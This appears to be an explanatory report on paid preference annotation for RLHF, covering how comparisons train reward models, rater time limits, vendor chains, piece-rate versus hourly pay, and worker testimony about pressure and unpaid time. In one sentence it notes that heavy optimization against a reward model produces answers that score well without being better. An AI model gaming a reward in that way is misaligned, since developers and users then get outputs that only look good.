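# Time limits, pay and incentives of commercial preference annotators

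## How paid comparisons become a reward model

Preference annotation is paid work in which a person reads a prompt and two answers from AI language models and records which answer is better. Companies that develop chatbots buy these judgments in bulk, mostly through outside firms, and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how well annotators would like it. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

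Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues for relying on people because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, and developers increasingly train on such automatic checks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity or pace no program can easily verify. Human comparisons are still useful for such tasks, although some of the paid work has since moved to writing rubrics, which are lists of scoring criteria.

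OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. A year later, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, reported 1.4 million comparisons.

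### One comparison, from order to delivery

The developer first signs a contract with a vendor, a company that recruits, pays and supervises the people who compare answers (raters, or annotators), and agrees with it on written instructions. Lambert describes a smaller contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over roughly six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer should expect to discard a larger share of those batches. One reason for the hurry is that a reward model becomes less accurate when it scores answers unlike the ones it learned from, and the chatbot's answers change during training. Meta therefore collected fresh comparisons on its newest model before each new round of training.

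The best public record of this process comes from the chip company NVIDIA, where Wang and colleagues published more than 40,000 comparisons and the instructions given to raters. They took prompts from two collections of real conversations between users and chatbots, and had two different models from a pool of 17 answer each prompt. They filtered out unsafe material and sent the pairs of answers to two vendors. Scale AI handled general, scientific and programming questions, and Translated handled languages other than English. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part.

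In each task, the rater reads the conversation so far and two candidate replies. The conversation averages 2,638 characters and each reply 1,695, so the rater has about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand English words, to read within the time allowed by the vendor's task timer. The rater then picks one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, or marks both replies as invalid. The rater also writes one or two sentences of justification. Raters on this project could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

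Other projects set different rules for annotators. Meta's raters wrote the prompt themselves, then chose between two answers. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a more recent family of reward models, could consult search engines and leading chatbots.

Between three and five raters judged each NVIDIA pair independently. The researchers dropped a pair if any rater called both replies invalid. Otherwise, they kept the three grades closest to one another. They discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and averaged the three grades if not. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, where negative numbers favour the first reply. The rule keeps −2, −2 and −1, whose average rounds to −2, and the pair goes into the dataset as "Response 1 is better". The two raters who preferred the second reply have no effect on the final grade. Pairs that average out to zero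 stay in the published data, but the researchers did not train reward models on them.

### From labels to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it produces one number for an answer where it used to produce the next word. To connect those numbers with raters' choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

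P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would choose A, because the gap is 1 and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. The prediction is 50 in 100 when the scores are equal and about 95 when the gap is 3. Since the prediction depends only on the gap, scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73, and a score means little without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

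Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. For each pair, the developer computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the total penalty over all pairs. If 73 of 100 raters preferred A, the gap between their scores that fits best is very close to 1. In practice, most pairs get only one label, so the model has to apply what it learned from other pairs, which it can do only by finding features that winning answers tend to share.

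A reward model predicts raters' choices more accurately when the two answers differ more. Meta's raters also recorded how strongly they preferred one answer, and the company changed the training penalty so that stronger preferences required a wider gap between the two answers' scores. *Llama 2* reports that, on held-out comparisons about helpfulness, the reward model picked the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had called one answer significantly better. When the rater had called the difference negligible or was unsure, the figure was 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Raters also disagree with each other more on close pairs, so the lower accuracy is probably due partly to the labels.

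The usual theory treats each label as one draw from a population, whereas *HelpSteer3-Preference* averages its raters' labels. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on collecting comparisons from ordinary users, interprets the formula's probability P as the share of all people who prefer A. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, note that this assumes the rater gave the pair proper attention. Their model allows for raters who sometimes pick at random. Random picks pull the observed shares towards 50% and so shrink the gaps between scores, but over many labels the better answer still comes out ahead. If most raters make mistakes in the same direction, however, the formula treats the shared mistake as a preference, and more labels only increase the reward model's confidence in it.

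Once the reward model is trained, the last stage needs no more human labels. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because too much optimization against the reward model produces answers that score well without being any better. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model against their English-language reward model and raised its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected pairs for both reward modeling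 and DPO.

No step in this process measures whether an answer is true. Lambert notes that the chosen answer may well be wrong, since the rater only has to prefer it to the one beside it. The score reflects whichever properties of answers correlate with raters' choices. Raters can judge length, layout, tone and whether the reply addresses the request by reading it, but they need a search or a test to find out whether a cited source exists or a piece of code runs. A rater who skips these checks may still favour correct answers somewhat, if correct answers also tend to read better, but the reward model then learns to reward how well an answer reads, and correctness only indirectly. The central question about paid comparisons is therefore which properties raters can check under the conditions of the job, and which of those reach the reward model as a result.

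One experiment suggests that reward models mostly learn what raters have in common. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The small gap suggests that the models did not rely heavily on individual quirks, but the test could not detect errors that all five groups shared, because those would have raised both numbers.

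### Who sets the conditions, and who may talk about them

At least one company, and often more, stands between the developer and the rater. Silva, writing for the Dutch research group SOMO in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counted at least 30 intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia with human data work, including preference comparisons. Some, such as Appen and TELUS Digital, are outsourcing firms that employ or contract workers. Others, such as Scale AI and Mercor, run platforms where large numbers of people pick up tasks online, often at a piece rate, a fixed payment per task. A single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the client usually keeps several vendors. Silva concludes that the large developers shape pay and deadlines even where they employ none of the workers, which seems very likely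 given how much vendors depend on individual clients.

Vendors may themselves subcontract. CWA, a US union that organises some of these workers, describes long chains of suppliers and platforms. The clearest documented case involves data labelling other than preference comparisons. In *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5*, Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025) examined Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that contracts some workers directly and reaches others through partner organisations in Syria, Afghanistan, Kenya and Lebanon. Two organisations therefore stand between a worker in Syria and the client, and the researchers initially found that the company lacked oversight of conditions in parts of its network.

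The choice of vendor may affect the labels. In the NVIDIA data, Scale AI's raters mostly judged one response "better", while Translated's ratings clustered around slight preferences and ties. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors train their raters differently, but they also say that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality.

Very little of this is public, mostly for contractual reasons. Amazon checks whether the employees of vendors in its cloud marketplace sign non-disclosure agreements. Amazon, Google and Meta declined in 2025 to say which annotation services they used. When SOMO asked Scale AI whether Amazon was a client, the company did not confirm it. Alyanak and colleagues tried to map the industry and found that much of the information about clients was "proprietary and confidential". Lambert writes that data contracts often forbid the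 buyer to release the data, and knows of no open model as of 2026 that comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Lambert adds in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that labs normally keep their labelling instructions private, so outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects what its raters were told to reward.

Developers' disclosures tend to be general. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data-labelling services and paid contractors among its data sources. The document for the later Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced by the monitoring site ConductAtlas, mentions workers who do "preference selection" under welfare standards in the company's procurement contracts, but does not specify what the standards require. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring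 of AI developers' openness, reported an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year before. Training data was among the most opaque areas.

Even the most open papers leave gaps about working conditions. Wang and colleagues name their vendors, list their raters' countries and reprint pages of instructions. Their ethics statement explains that Scale AI sets pay according to skill, project and local cost of living, but it gives no amount, and the paper never states how many minutes raters were allowed per comparison.

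### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Papers that accompany a published dataset are the best source on how a particular project ran, because the people who ran the project wrote them and anyone can inspect the labels. These papers still describe the project from the point of view of those who paid for the labels.

Vendor documents, such as instructions, contracts and policies, come next. They are good evidence of the rules but weaker evidence of what happens in practice. Humans in the Loop had a minimum rate of €4 an hour, but its audit of its own payments in late 2024 found that workers in some places could be losing up to 40% of their expected earnings to bank fees and other deductions.

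Surveys of workers can reveal that kind of discrepancy, but samples can be small, and the workers who respond may differ from those who don't. Alyanak and colleagues had 19 survey responses and six long interviews, which they checked against documents and meetings with managers.

Press interviews are the weakest evidence of how common a practice is, because they rely on a few people, often anonymous, but they sometimes cover projects that no other source does. Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code* describes contractors for the data company Snorkel who compared code from two models without knowing which versions they were judging. The reporters had also seen the project guidelines, so the account is much stronger than testimony alone.

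Only a controlled experiment can show how extra time affects the labels, for example by giving one group of raters three minutes and another group ten. Such experiments do not measure how much time vendors actually allow, and their volunteers may work differently from people whose income depends on the next task.

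## How many minutes a rater gets

The shortest documented limit for rating an answer is three minutes, which Google contractors had when working on the Bard chatbot in 2023. In 2025, raters elsewhere in Google's supply chain reported having five minutes. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, contractors took about ten minutes per comparison on average. These numbers mean little without knowing how long the answers were and what happened to raters who ran over time, and the sources give only partial information on both.

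### Google's contractors

The three-minute figure comes from documents that contractors shared with Bloomberg. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes convoluted instructions for auditing answers, with deadlines "as short as three minutes". Six people then working on Google projects told Bloomberg that over the previous year, as Google raced to catch up with OpenAI, their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex. They judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without any special expertise. One rater at the vendor Appen had to compare two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rate them for helpfulness and relevance.

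Documents support the three-minute figure, so there is little reason to doubt it. But it is the shortest deadline in a range, and Alba doesn't give the typical deadline or the length of the answers. Three minutes could be plenty of time to rate two short paragraphs about a film star.

Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy. A short deadline would be easier to defend for that kind of task. But the guidelines told raters to check that answers contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, using what they already knew or a quick web search. So at least some raters had to consider accuracy, if only to a low standard.

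In 2023 Google also began using raters from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. By May 2025 GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 of them and had hired more through staffing agencies, according to Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes an account from a worker at one of these agencies, Digitive. She said she checked facts all day, with five minutes per task and managers who watched her times closely. Andrew Lauzon, who worked for GlobalLogic itself, also mentioned five minutes. He said managers did not want raters to spend an hour on their own research and told them to ask Google's chatbot Gemini about anything they did not know.

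This is testimony, and Lauzon was a union member who lost his job in August 2025. Still, the two accounts match and come from people with different employers.

Another Digitive worker remembered the man in charge of all the Google rating projects saying in a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". His stated reason was that the company had not yet secured the project. Raters had reason to take the warning seriously. Fraizer reports hundreds of layoffs at GlobalLogic in the first months of 2025, and *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports more than 200 in August. Neither article shows that the slowest raters were laid off first. GlobalLogic told Lauzon the project was winding down, while many workers suspected they had lost their jobs for complaining about pay and conditions.

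Since 2023, Google has said that its suppliers employ the raters and determine their working conditions, which in the 2023 statement included "hours and tasks assigned". In September 2025 it added that it audits suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. In the statements that these articles quote, Google disputes one claim about how the timers worked, but not the limits themselves.

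### What happens when the time runs out

A five-minute timer means different things at different vendors, depending on what happens in the sixth minute.

At GlobalLogic's subcontractors, the average estimated time (AET) seems to work mainly as a target. Going over it affects a rater's standing, and the rater may not know by how much. A Digitive contractor called the AET "the almighty driver" and said that raters often realized only halfway through a task that the estimate was unrealistic. They could not tell whether their colleagues were doing any better, so they did not know whether they were safely in the middle of the group or falling behind. In 2023 Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater who had written to Congress about the pace of work, told Alba that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputes this claim. It also said that Appen handled all performance reviews, and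 Appen did not respond.

Elsewhere the limit applies directly to pay. A rater at Telus, another of Google's vendors, said that a person who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task is paid for five, which halves their hourly pay. The rater was partly guessing at how the system worked ("I think what is going on is"). The rater's example was a video, possibly hours long, that had to be checked for rule violations in five minutes, but the same would apply to a pair of long answers.

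A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that on some projects an unfinished task with a one-hour limit would expire at the end of the hour and pay nothing. The longer a rater works on such a task, the more unpaid time they risk. A rater who starts a six-minute check after 55 minutes loses pay for the whole hour. The same worker recalled projects where raters were expected to average five minutes per task, including reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback.

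The most recent account concerns Mercor, which pays professionals by the hour to produce training data. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language article, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One, a retail specialist who wrote requests designed to make a model fail, had her time per task cut from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. Her job differs from comparing two answers, so these figures can't be used to estimate time limits for comparisons. The downward trend is more relevant, since nearly all the workers interviewed said that as projects went on, requirements grew while the allotted time and the pay shrank.

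Mercor's workers install a program called Insightful, which records their working time to the second and can mark some of it as unproductive. One worker, a television writer, noticed that colleagues who mentioned in the group chat that they had exceeded the time limit were sometimes gone the next day. He started switching the program off while he read the instructions, and if he reached the limit, he stopped recording his time and finished the task unpaid. Mercor says it needs the software to keep accurate records of hours and catch cheating.

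If this habit is common, the recorded times are too short. A client who looked at the logs would see people finishing comfortably within the limit and might reasonably conclude that it could be shortened. If a vendor bases its estimates on logged times, as the phrase "average estimated time" suggests, unpaid overtime would lower the next estimate. Workers can only guess at how vendors calculate the estimates, so this effect is plausible but unconfirmed.

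It is also unclear who sets the number of minutes. Google points to its suppliers. The meeting at Digitive suggests that a supplier's managers press for faster work because they are competing for a client's contract. Both can be true, since a client that picks suppliers partly on speed and price doesn't need to set the number itself. US law has not settled who is responsible either. In January 2025 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google was a joint employer of a different group of contractors, but a court nullified the decision in April.

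| Vendor and year of report | Work | Time allowed | If the worker runs over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's contractors, including Appen, 2023 | Auditing chatbot answers | As little as 3 minutes | An automatic flag, according to a worker; Google disputes this | Alba |
| Digitive, for GlobalLogic, 2025 | Fact-checking | 5 minutes | Pressure from managers, including a threat to jobs | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
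| Telus, 2025 | Reviewing videos | 5 minutes | No pay for the extra time | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Outlier, 2025 | Various, including grading long texts | About 5 minutes on some projects, at most an hour on others | On some projects, the task expires unpaid | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Mercor, 2026 | Writing requests that defeat a model | 8 hours, later 5, later 3.5 | Fear of removal, so some work off the clock | 凤凰网 |

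### How many raters find the time too short

AWU-CWA and TechEquity made the best attempt to count such complaints. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet AETs, and more than half of those felt the AETs were often too short to complete the task accurately.

If everyone answered the question, the group with AETs had about 110 people, and "more than half" means at least 56, or roughly a third of the whole sample. The report gives no exact percentage for "more than half". It says that more than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the AET was too short, and that 33% did so frequently every week. A vendor may well want raters to skip or pass on tasks they cannot finish. But the task then goes to another rater with the same AET, and the pairs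 that need the most time may end up with the raters most willing to hurry.

These percentages are probably too high because of how the researchers recruited respondents. They tested the questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then posted it on major social media platforms and shared it through workers' networks, and people chose whether to take part. Someone with a grievance has more reason to fill in a union's questionnaire than someone who finds the job tolerable, and people in a worker network are more likely to have heard and discussed complaints about timers. The union was also campaigning on behalf of GlobalLogic's raters at the time. In its press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), it called on data workers to join the fight. The survey missed people who had already quit over the pace and those too worried about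 their confidentiality agreements to answer, which may have lowered the figures, but this effect is likely to be smaller.

Besides preference raters, the sample also includes content writers, search quality raters and internet safety evaluators at 28 vendors, and the report does not separate the AET answers by job. Its figures are also slightly inconsistent, with the share of independent contractors given as 23% in one passage and 19% in another.

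The survey is good evidence that the complaint extends well beyond a few people whom journalists happened to meet, but for these reasons it does not establish that half of all US raters have too little time. It also measures opinion, and a rater who feels rushed may still choose the right answer, so judging whether raters have enough time requires looking at what the task involves.

### What fits into the time

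A prompt of 100 words and two answers of 500 words each add up to 1,100 words. An adult reads ordinary English prose at about 240 words a minute, so reading everything once takes about 4.6 minutes. The average comparison in the NVIDIA project was about as long.

Suppose also that each answer makes ten factual claims and that checking a claim takes one minute, which is optimistic if the rater has to find a reliable source and read the relevant part. Checking all 20 claims would take 20 minutes, and the whole comparison would take nearly 25, not counting the time to write a justification.

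| Timer | Time left after reading | Claims the rater can check, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | None | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 25 seconds | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 10.4 minutes | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 25.4 minutes | 20, with about 5 minutes to spare |

A rater with three minutes runs out of time 120 words into the second answer. Five minutes is enough to read both answers and pick one, but not to look anything up. Fifteen minutes is enough to check ten claims, which is half of them. If the rater picks those ten at random and one answer contains a single false claim, the chance of finding the error is 50%.

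Several of these assumptions are too strict. Raters can skim, and at 400 words a minute they would finish reading in under three minutes, though they would also be more likely to miss a claim that looks odd. They can choose which claims to check, and they can skip any claim that both answers make, because a shared error doesn't affect which answer is better. If the answers agree on seven of their ten claims, only three in each need checking, and the task takes a little under 11 minutes. That fits easily into 15 minutes but is about twice what a five-minute timer allows.

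The length of the answers matters most. A 100-word prompt and two 150-word answers take 1.7 minutes to read, so a three-minute timer leaves time for one quick search, which is about as much checking as Google's 2023 guidelines asked for. A three-minute limit is therefore not absurd in itself, but the spare time shrinks quickly as answers grow. If the two answers are 310 words each, reading takes the full three minutes and leaves no time for checking. A vendor that keeps the same timer when the client's models start to write longer answers therefore reduces the time raters have for checking.

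A rater's knowledge also matters, since a pharmacist may spot a wrong dose while reading at normal speed. This is a reason to match raters to subjects, but the contractors who spoke to Alba were handling medical and legal answers without a background in those subjects.

### Times in research projects

Few developers' papers give a figure for how long comparisons take under easier conditions. *WebGPT*, the most useful exception, reports an average of about ten minutes. OpenAI hired 56 contractors through Upwork and the data company Surge AI, most of them with at least an undergraduate degree, and paid them by the hour instead of by the task. The average therefore records how long people took when working faster did not raise their hourly pay, whereas the vendors' figures are limits or targets.

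The contractors spent those ten minutes checking the model's answers against the references it had attached, not searching the web. For each claim, they judged only whether a reliable reference supported it or it was common knowledge. The researchers decided against requiring independent research because it would have been "difficult and subjective". In the full procedure, contractors read an answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, did the same for the second answer, and then compared the two. For most of the project, they had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, only the final verdict was required.

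The ten-minute average was for a task in which someone else had already found the evidence and most of the paperwork was optional. A rater with five minutes and no references has half the time for a harder task. Even with this much time, two contractors agreed on 73% of comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. The paper has no faster group to compare, so it doesn't show whether agreement would have been lower at three minutes. The researchers acknowledge that their method departs from the "conventional wisdom that human labelling tasks should be quick and repeatable".

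Some comparisons are quick. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, raters compared summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers left out posts longer than 512 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 380 English words, and the reference summaries had at most 48 tokens. A rater could read the longest post and two such summaries in about two minutes. The post also contained everything needed to check a summary. A habit of comparing quickly works for this material but not for a chatbot's advice on blood pressure medication, which raters have to check against evidence on the web.

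Minutes per comparison can also make careful reading look rushed when raters rank several answers at once, as the InstructGPT contractors did. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons. If each answer had 500 words, reading all nine would take about 19 minutes, or 32 seconds per comparison, whereas reading a single pair would take 4.6 minutes.

The NVIDIA dataset's paper states no time limit, but the average lengths imply that reading alone takes a little over four minutes. Anyone who finished a pair of average length or longer in three minutes was skimming.

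Companies have a clear reason to want short times. *WebGPT* used 21,548 comparisons, which at ten minutes each comes to about 3,600 hours of work. At the same pace, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* would have taken more than 230,000 hours, and each additional minute per comparison would have added about 23,000.

A buyer with a fixed budget can also pay for more raters instead of more minutes per rater. Fifteen minutes of paid time covers one rater with a 15-minute timer or five raters with three minutes each. The extra opinions help offset one rater's slips, but they help much less in catching a false claim in a 500-word answer. In the example above, the rater with 15 minutes has an even chance of finding the claim, while all five raters with three minutes run out of time before they can look anything up.

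## How raters are paid and what the pay rewards

Whether raters spend enough time on a comparison depends partly on who bears the cost of that time. Under a piece rate the rater does, because a slow task earns no more than a quick one, while under plain hourly pay the vendor or its client does. Vendors also mix the two, and some forms of hourly pay work just like a piece rate once a task runs long.

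### Who bears the cost of a slow task

A rater who is paid $3 per task and needs ten minutes to read two answers and choose one can complete six tasks an hour and earn $18. If the rater spends five more minutes on each task checking facts, only four fit into an hour, and the hourly wage drops to $12.

A rater paid a flat $18 an hour earns the same at either speed. The vendor pays for the extra five minutes unless its contract lets it bill the AI developer for raters' hours. If the vendor charges the developer per comparison instead, it earns less on every slow task, so its managers have a reason to push for speed even when raters have no reason to hurry.

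A cap on paid time shifts the cost of slow work back to the rater. Suppose the vendor pays $18 an hour for at most ten minutes per task. A 15-minute task then earns $3, or $12 an hour, the same as under a piece rate of $3 per task. The two systems differ only when the rater finishes in less than ten minutes. A rater who takes six minutes makes $30 an hour at the piece rate but still $18 under the cap, so the cap lowers hourly earnings for slow work without raising them for fast work. The Telus rater who reported getting five minutes' pay for ten minutes' work was describing this kind of cap.

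Outlier has used a harsher version, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. When the on-screen timer reaches the limit, a rater can abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate. If the task is still unfinished after this overtime, it can expire unpaid. One American teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other, and faced going unpaid for the task.

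The following table applies each rule to the same comparison. The dollar amounts are illustrative.

| Pay structure | Hourly wage at 10 minutes per task | Hourly wage at 15 minutes per task | Who bears the cost of the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 per task | $18 | $12 | Rater |
| $18 an hour | $18 | $18 | Vendor or developer |
| $18 an hour, at most 10 paid minutes per task | $18 | $12 | Rater |
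| $18 an hour, half rate after 10 minutes | $18 | $15 | Both |
| $18 an hour plus 50 cents per task | $21 | $20 | Mostly vendor or developer |

As the last row shows, a small bonus for volume adds only mild pressure to hurry. A bonus for quality encourages raters to slow down, but it has to be large. A rater on the $3 piece rate would need another $1.50 per task to break even on five minutes of checking. The vendor would also need a way to measure quality, such as hidden test tasks.

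### The vendor's case for hourly pay

The vendor Mercor recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project, in *Incentive Structures*, its guide for companies that buy training data. Mercor concedes that a price per task makes costs predictable and gives vendors a reason to work efficiently, but says that raters paid per task take shortcuts, rush through the instructions and do the minimum that keeps them out of trouble. They also skip hard tasks in favour of easy ones, which skews the buyer's dataset.

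Mercor also argues that hourly pay lets the developer revise a task without renegotiating the price. A vendor that pays per task has to estimate how long each task takes, and agreeing on a price can take weeks. The instructions then almost always change within a month, and unless the price changes too, raters do more work for the same money.

Mercor has a commercial interest in this advice. It takes a fixed percentage of what raters earn, so it makes more money when they earn more or work longer. If the fee were 30%, Mercor would make $30 an hour from a rater earning $100 an hour and $6 from one earning $20. Mercor acknowledges part of the problem in its guide: vendors on such contracts may recommend people who are more qualified, and more expensive, than the job requires. It gives no measurements of label quality under the two systems, and its statement that many top AI labs have adopted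 hourly pay is also a sales argument. Still, its reasoning about piece rates follows from simple arithmetic. Mercor also lists the main drawback of its own recommendation, that raters paid by the hour have no financial reason to be efficient. At $18 an hour, a rater who stretches a ten-minute task to twenty minutes earns $6 for it instead of $3.

As remedies, Mercor suggests hiring experts, making sure they find the work meaningful, monitoring how long each person takes and dealing with obvious outliers. It also suggests capping the paid time per task, but warns that a cap discourages raters from taking complex tasks. Both monitoring and caps restore some of the pressure to work quickly that hourly pay removed. A rater who expects to lose the job for working slowly will hurry even if the hourly wage stays the same, as did the Mercor worker who stopped the clock and finished tasks unpaid.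 OpenAI's *WebGPT* project, by contrast, paid by the hour and accepted slow work.

Hourly pay also requires a record of the hours. The guide mentions Hubstaff, a program that tracks working time, and Outlier's raters told AlgorithmWatch that they had to pause a Hubstaff timer to go to the toilet. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe in October 2026 over Outlier's monitoring and identity checks. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

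### When careful work pays for itself

A rater on a piece rate could recover the lost wages if the vendor accepted careful work more often. Let q be the fraction of tasks that the vendor accepts and pays for. At $3 a task,

hourly wage = 60 × 3 × q / minutes per task

Spending fifteen minutes on a task instead of ten cuts the hourly wage by a third unless the acceptance rate, q, rises by half. A rater whose work passes 60% of the time would need to reach 90%, which is conceivable, but a rater who starts at 80% would need an impossible 120%. The rater at 80% makes $14.40 an hour at ten minutes per task, but would make only $12 at fifteen even if every task passed. With every task passing, that rater could spend at most 12.5 minutes per task without earning less than before. At one minute per factual claim, the extra 2.5 minutes is enough for two claims.

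This calculation assumes that a rejected task costs the rater only the $3. If rejections can also lead to removal from the project, careful work becomes more attractive. In 15 minutes, the faster rater completes one and a half tasks, earning $3.60 and having 0.3 tasks rejected on average, while the slower rater earns $3 with no rejections. The slower pace pays better once each rejection carries an expected future loss of more than $2. If losing the project would cost the rater $400, that means a removal rate above one per 200 rejections.

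The threat of dismissal can encourage careful work if the vendor dismisses raters for rejected work, but it gives them a further reason to hurry if the vendor dismisses them for slow times, as Digitive's raters feared. Raters also benefit from slowing down only if reviewers notice the errors that extra checking would prevent. If a reviewer reads as quickly as the rater did and misses the same false claim, five minutes of checking would have cost the rater $1.50 without changing q.

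Raters may not always do what the pay rewards. Some will check a medical answer because they care whether it is right. But checking lowers their earnings, which is hardest on the raters who most need the money.

### Unpaid hours

The contract rate usually covers only time spent on accepted tasks. The effective hourly wage is total pay divided by all hours spent, including qualification tests, training, meetings, waiting and rejected work.

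John, a doctoral student in Brighton who evaluated chatbot answers for Outlier, had a rate of $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. At the full rate for every paid hour, he would have made $540 in 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour. He actually earned less, because some of his paid work was overtime or extra training tasks at reduced rates. A few other Outlier workers who counted all their time gave rough estimates of about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

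In a broader 2022 study quoted by AlgorithmWatch, platform workers in the Global South reported working 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that ratio, a nominal $15 an hour becomes a little under $10. The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity also found low wages and unpaid waiting among data workers in the United States.

Unpaid training lowers a rater's effective wage more on short projects than on long ones. If a rater spends three unpaid hours learning the instructions for an $18-an-hour project and then works 30 paid hours, the effective wage is about $16.40. If the project ends after six paid hours, it is $12. John once prepared for two hours for a project that never started. Raters who have been through this have good reason to skim the next set of instructions, and may then never learn how the developer defines a good answer.

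A rater may earn less than the hourly rate implies, because the vendor can withhold money already earned. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch about spending roughly five hours a day for three days on Outlier, comparing answers from two AI models. Before the worker received the $20 to $30 earned, Outlier suspended the account for an unspecified breach of policy and paid nothing. This is only one person's report, but it concerns the task that produces preference data.

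### Pay in late 2026

Advertised pay for specialists rose to hundreds of dollars an hour in 2026, while reported rates for general raters stayed close to ordinary low wages. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* summarises many platforms' public job boards. On December 4, 2026, it counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. Its figures in the table are each platform's median advertised rate, from the lowest-paying platform to the highest.

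| Field | Rate per hour | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 to $180 | Platform medians, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Law | $20 to $141 | Platform medians, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Finance and accounting | $18 to $180 | Platform medians, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Software and IT | $30 to $110 | Platform medians, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
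| All work in English, general and specialist | $12 to $160 | Platform medians, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |

Headline rates tend to come from the top of these ranges. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. The $400 offer is almost three times the highest platform median for law. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more for specialists, which is more typical of the upper half of the market.

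Pay varies widely between platforms, even within one field. Among roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance, the median rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Differences between countries can't explain the whole gap, though differences in the work might. Many specialists write difficult prompts or scoring rubrics, so these rates do not show what a doctor earns for comparing two answers.

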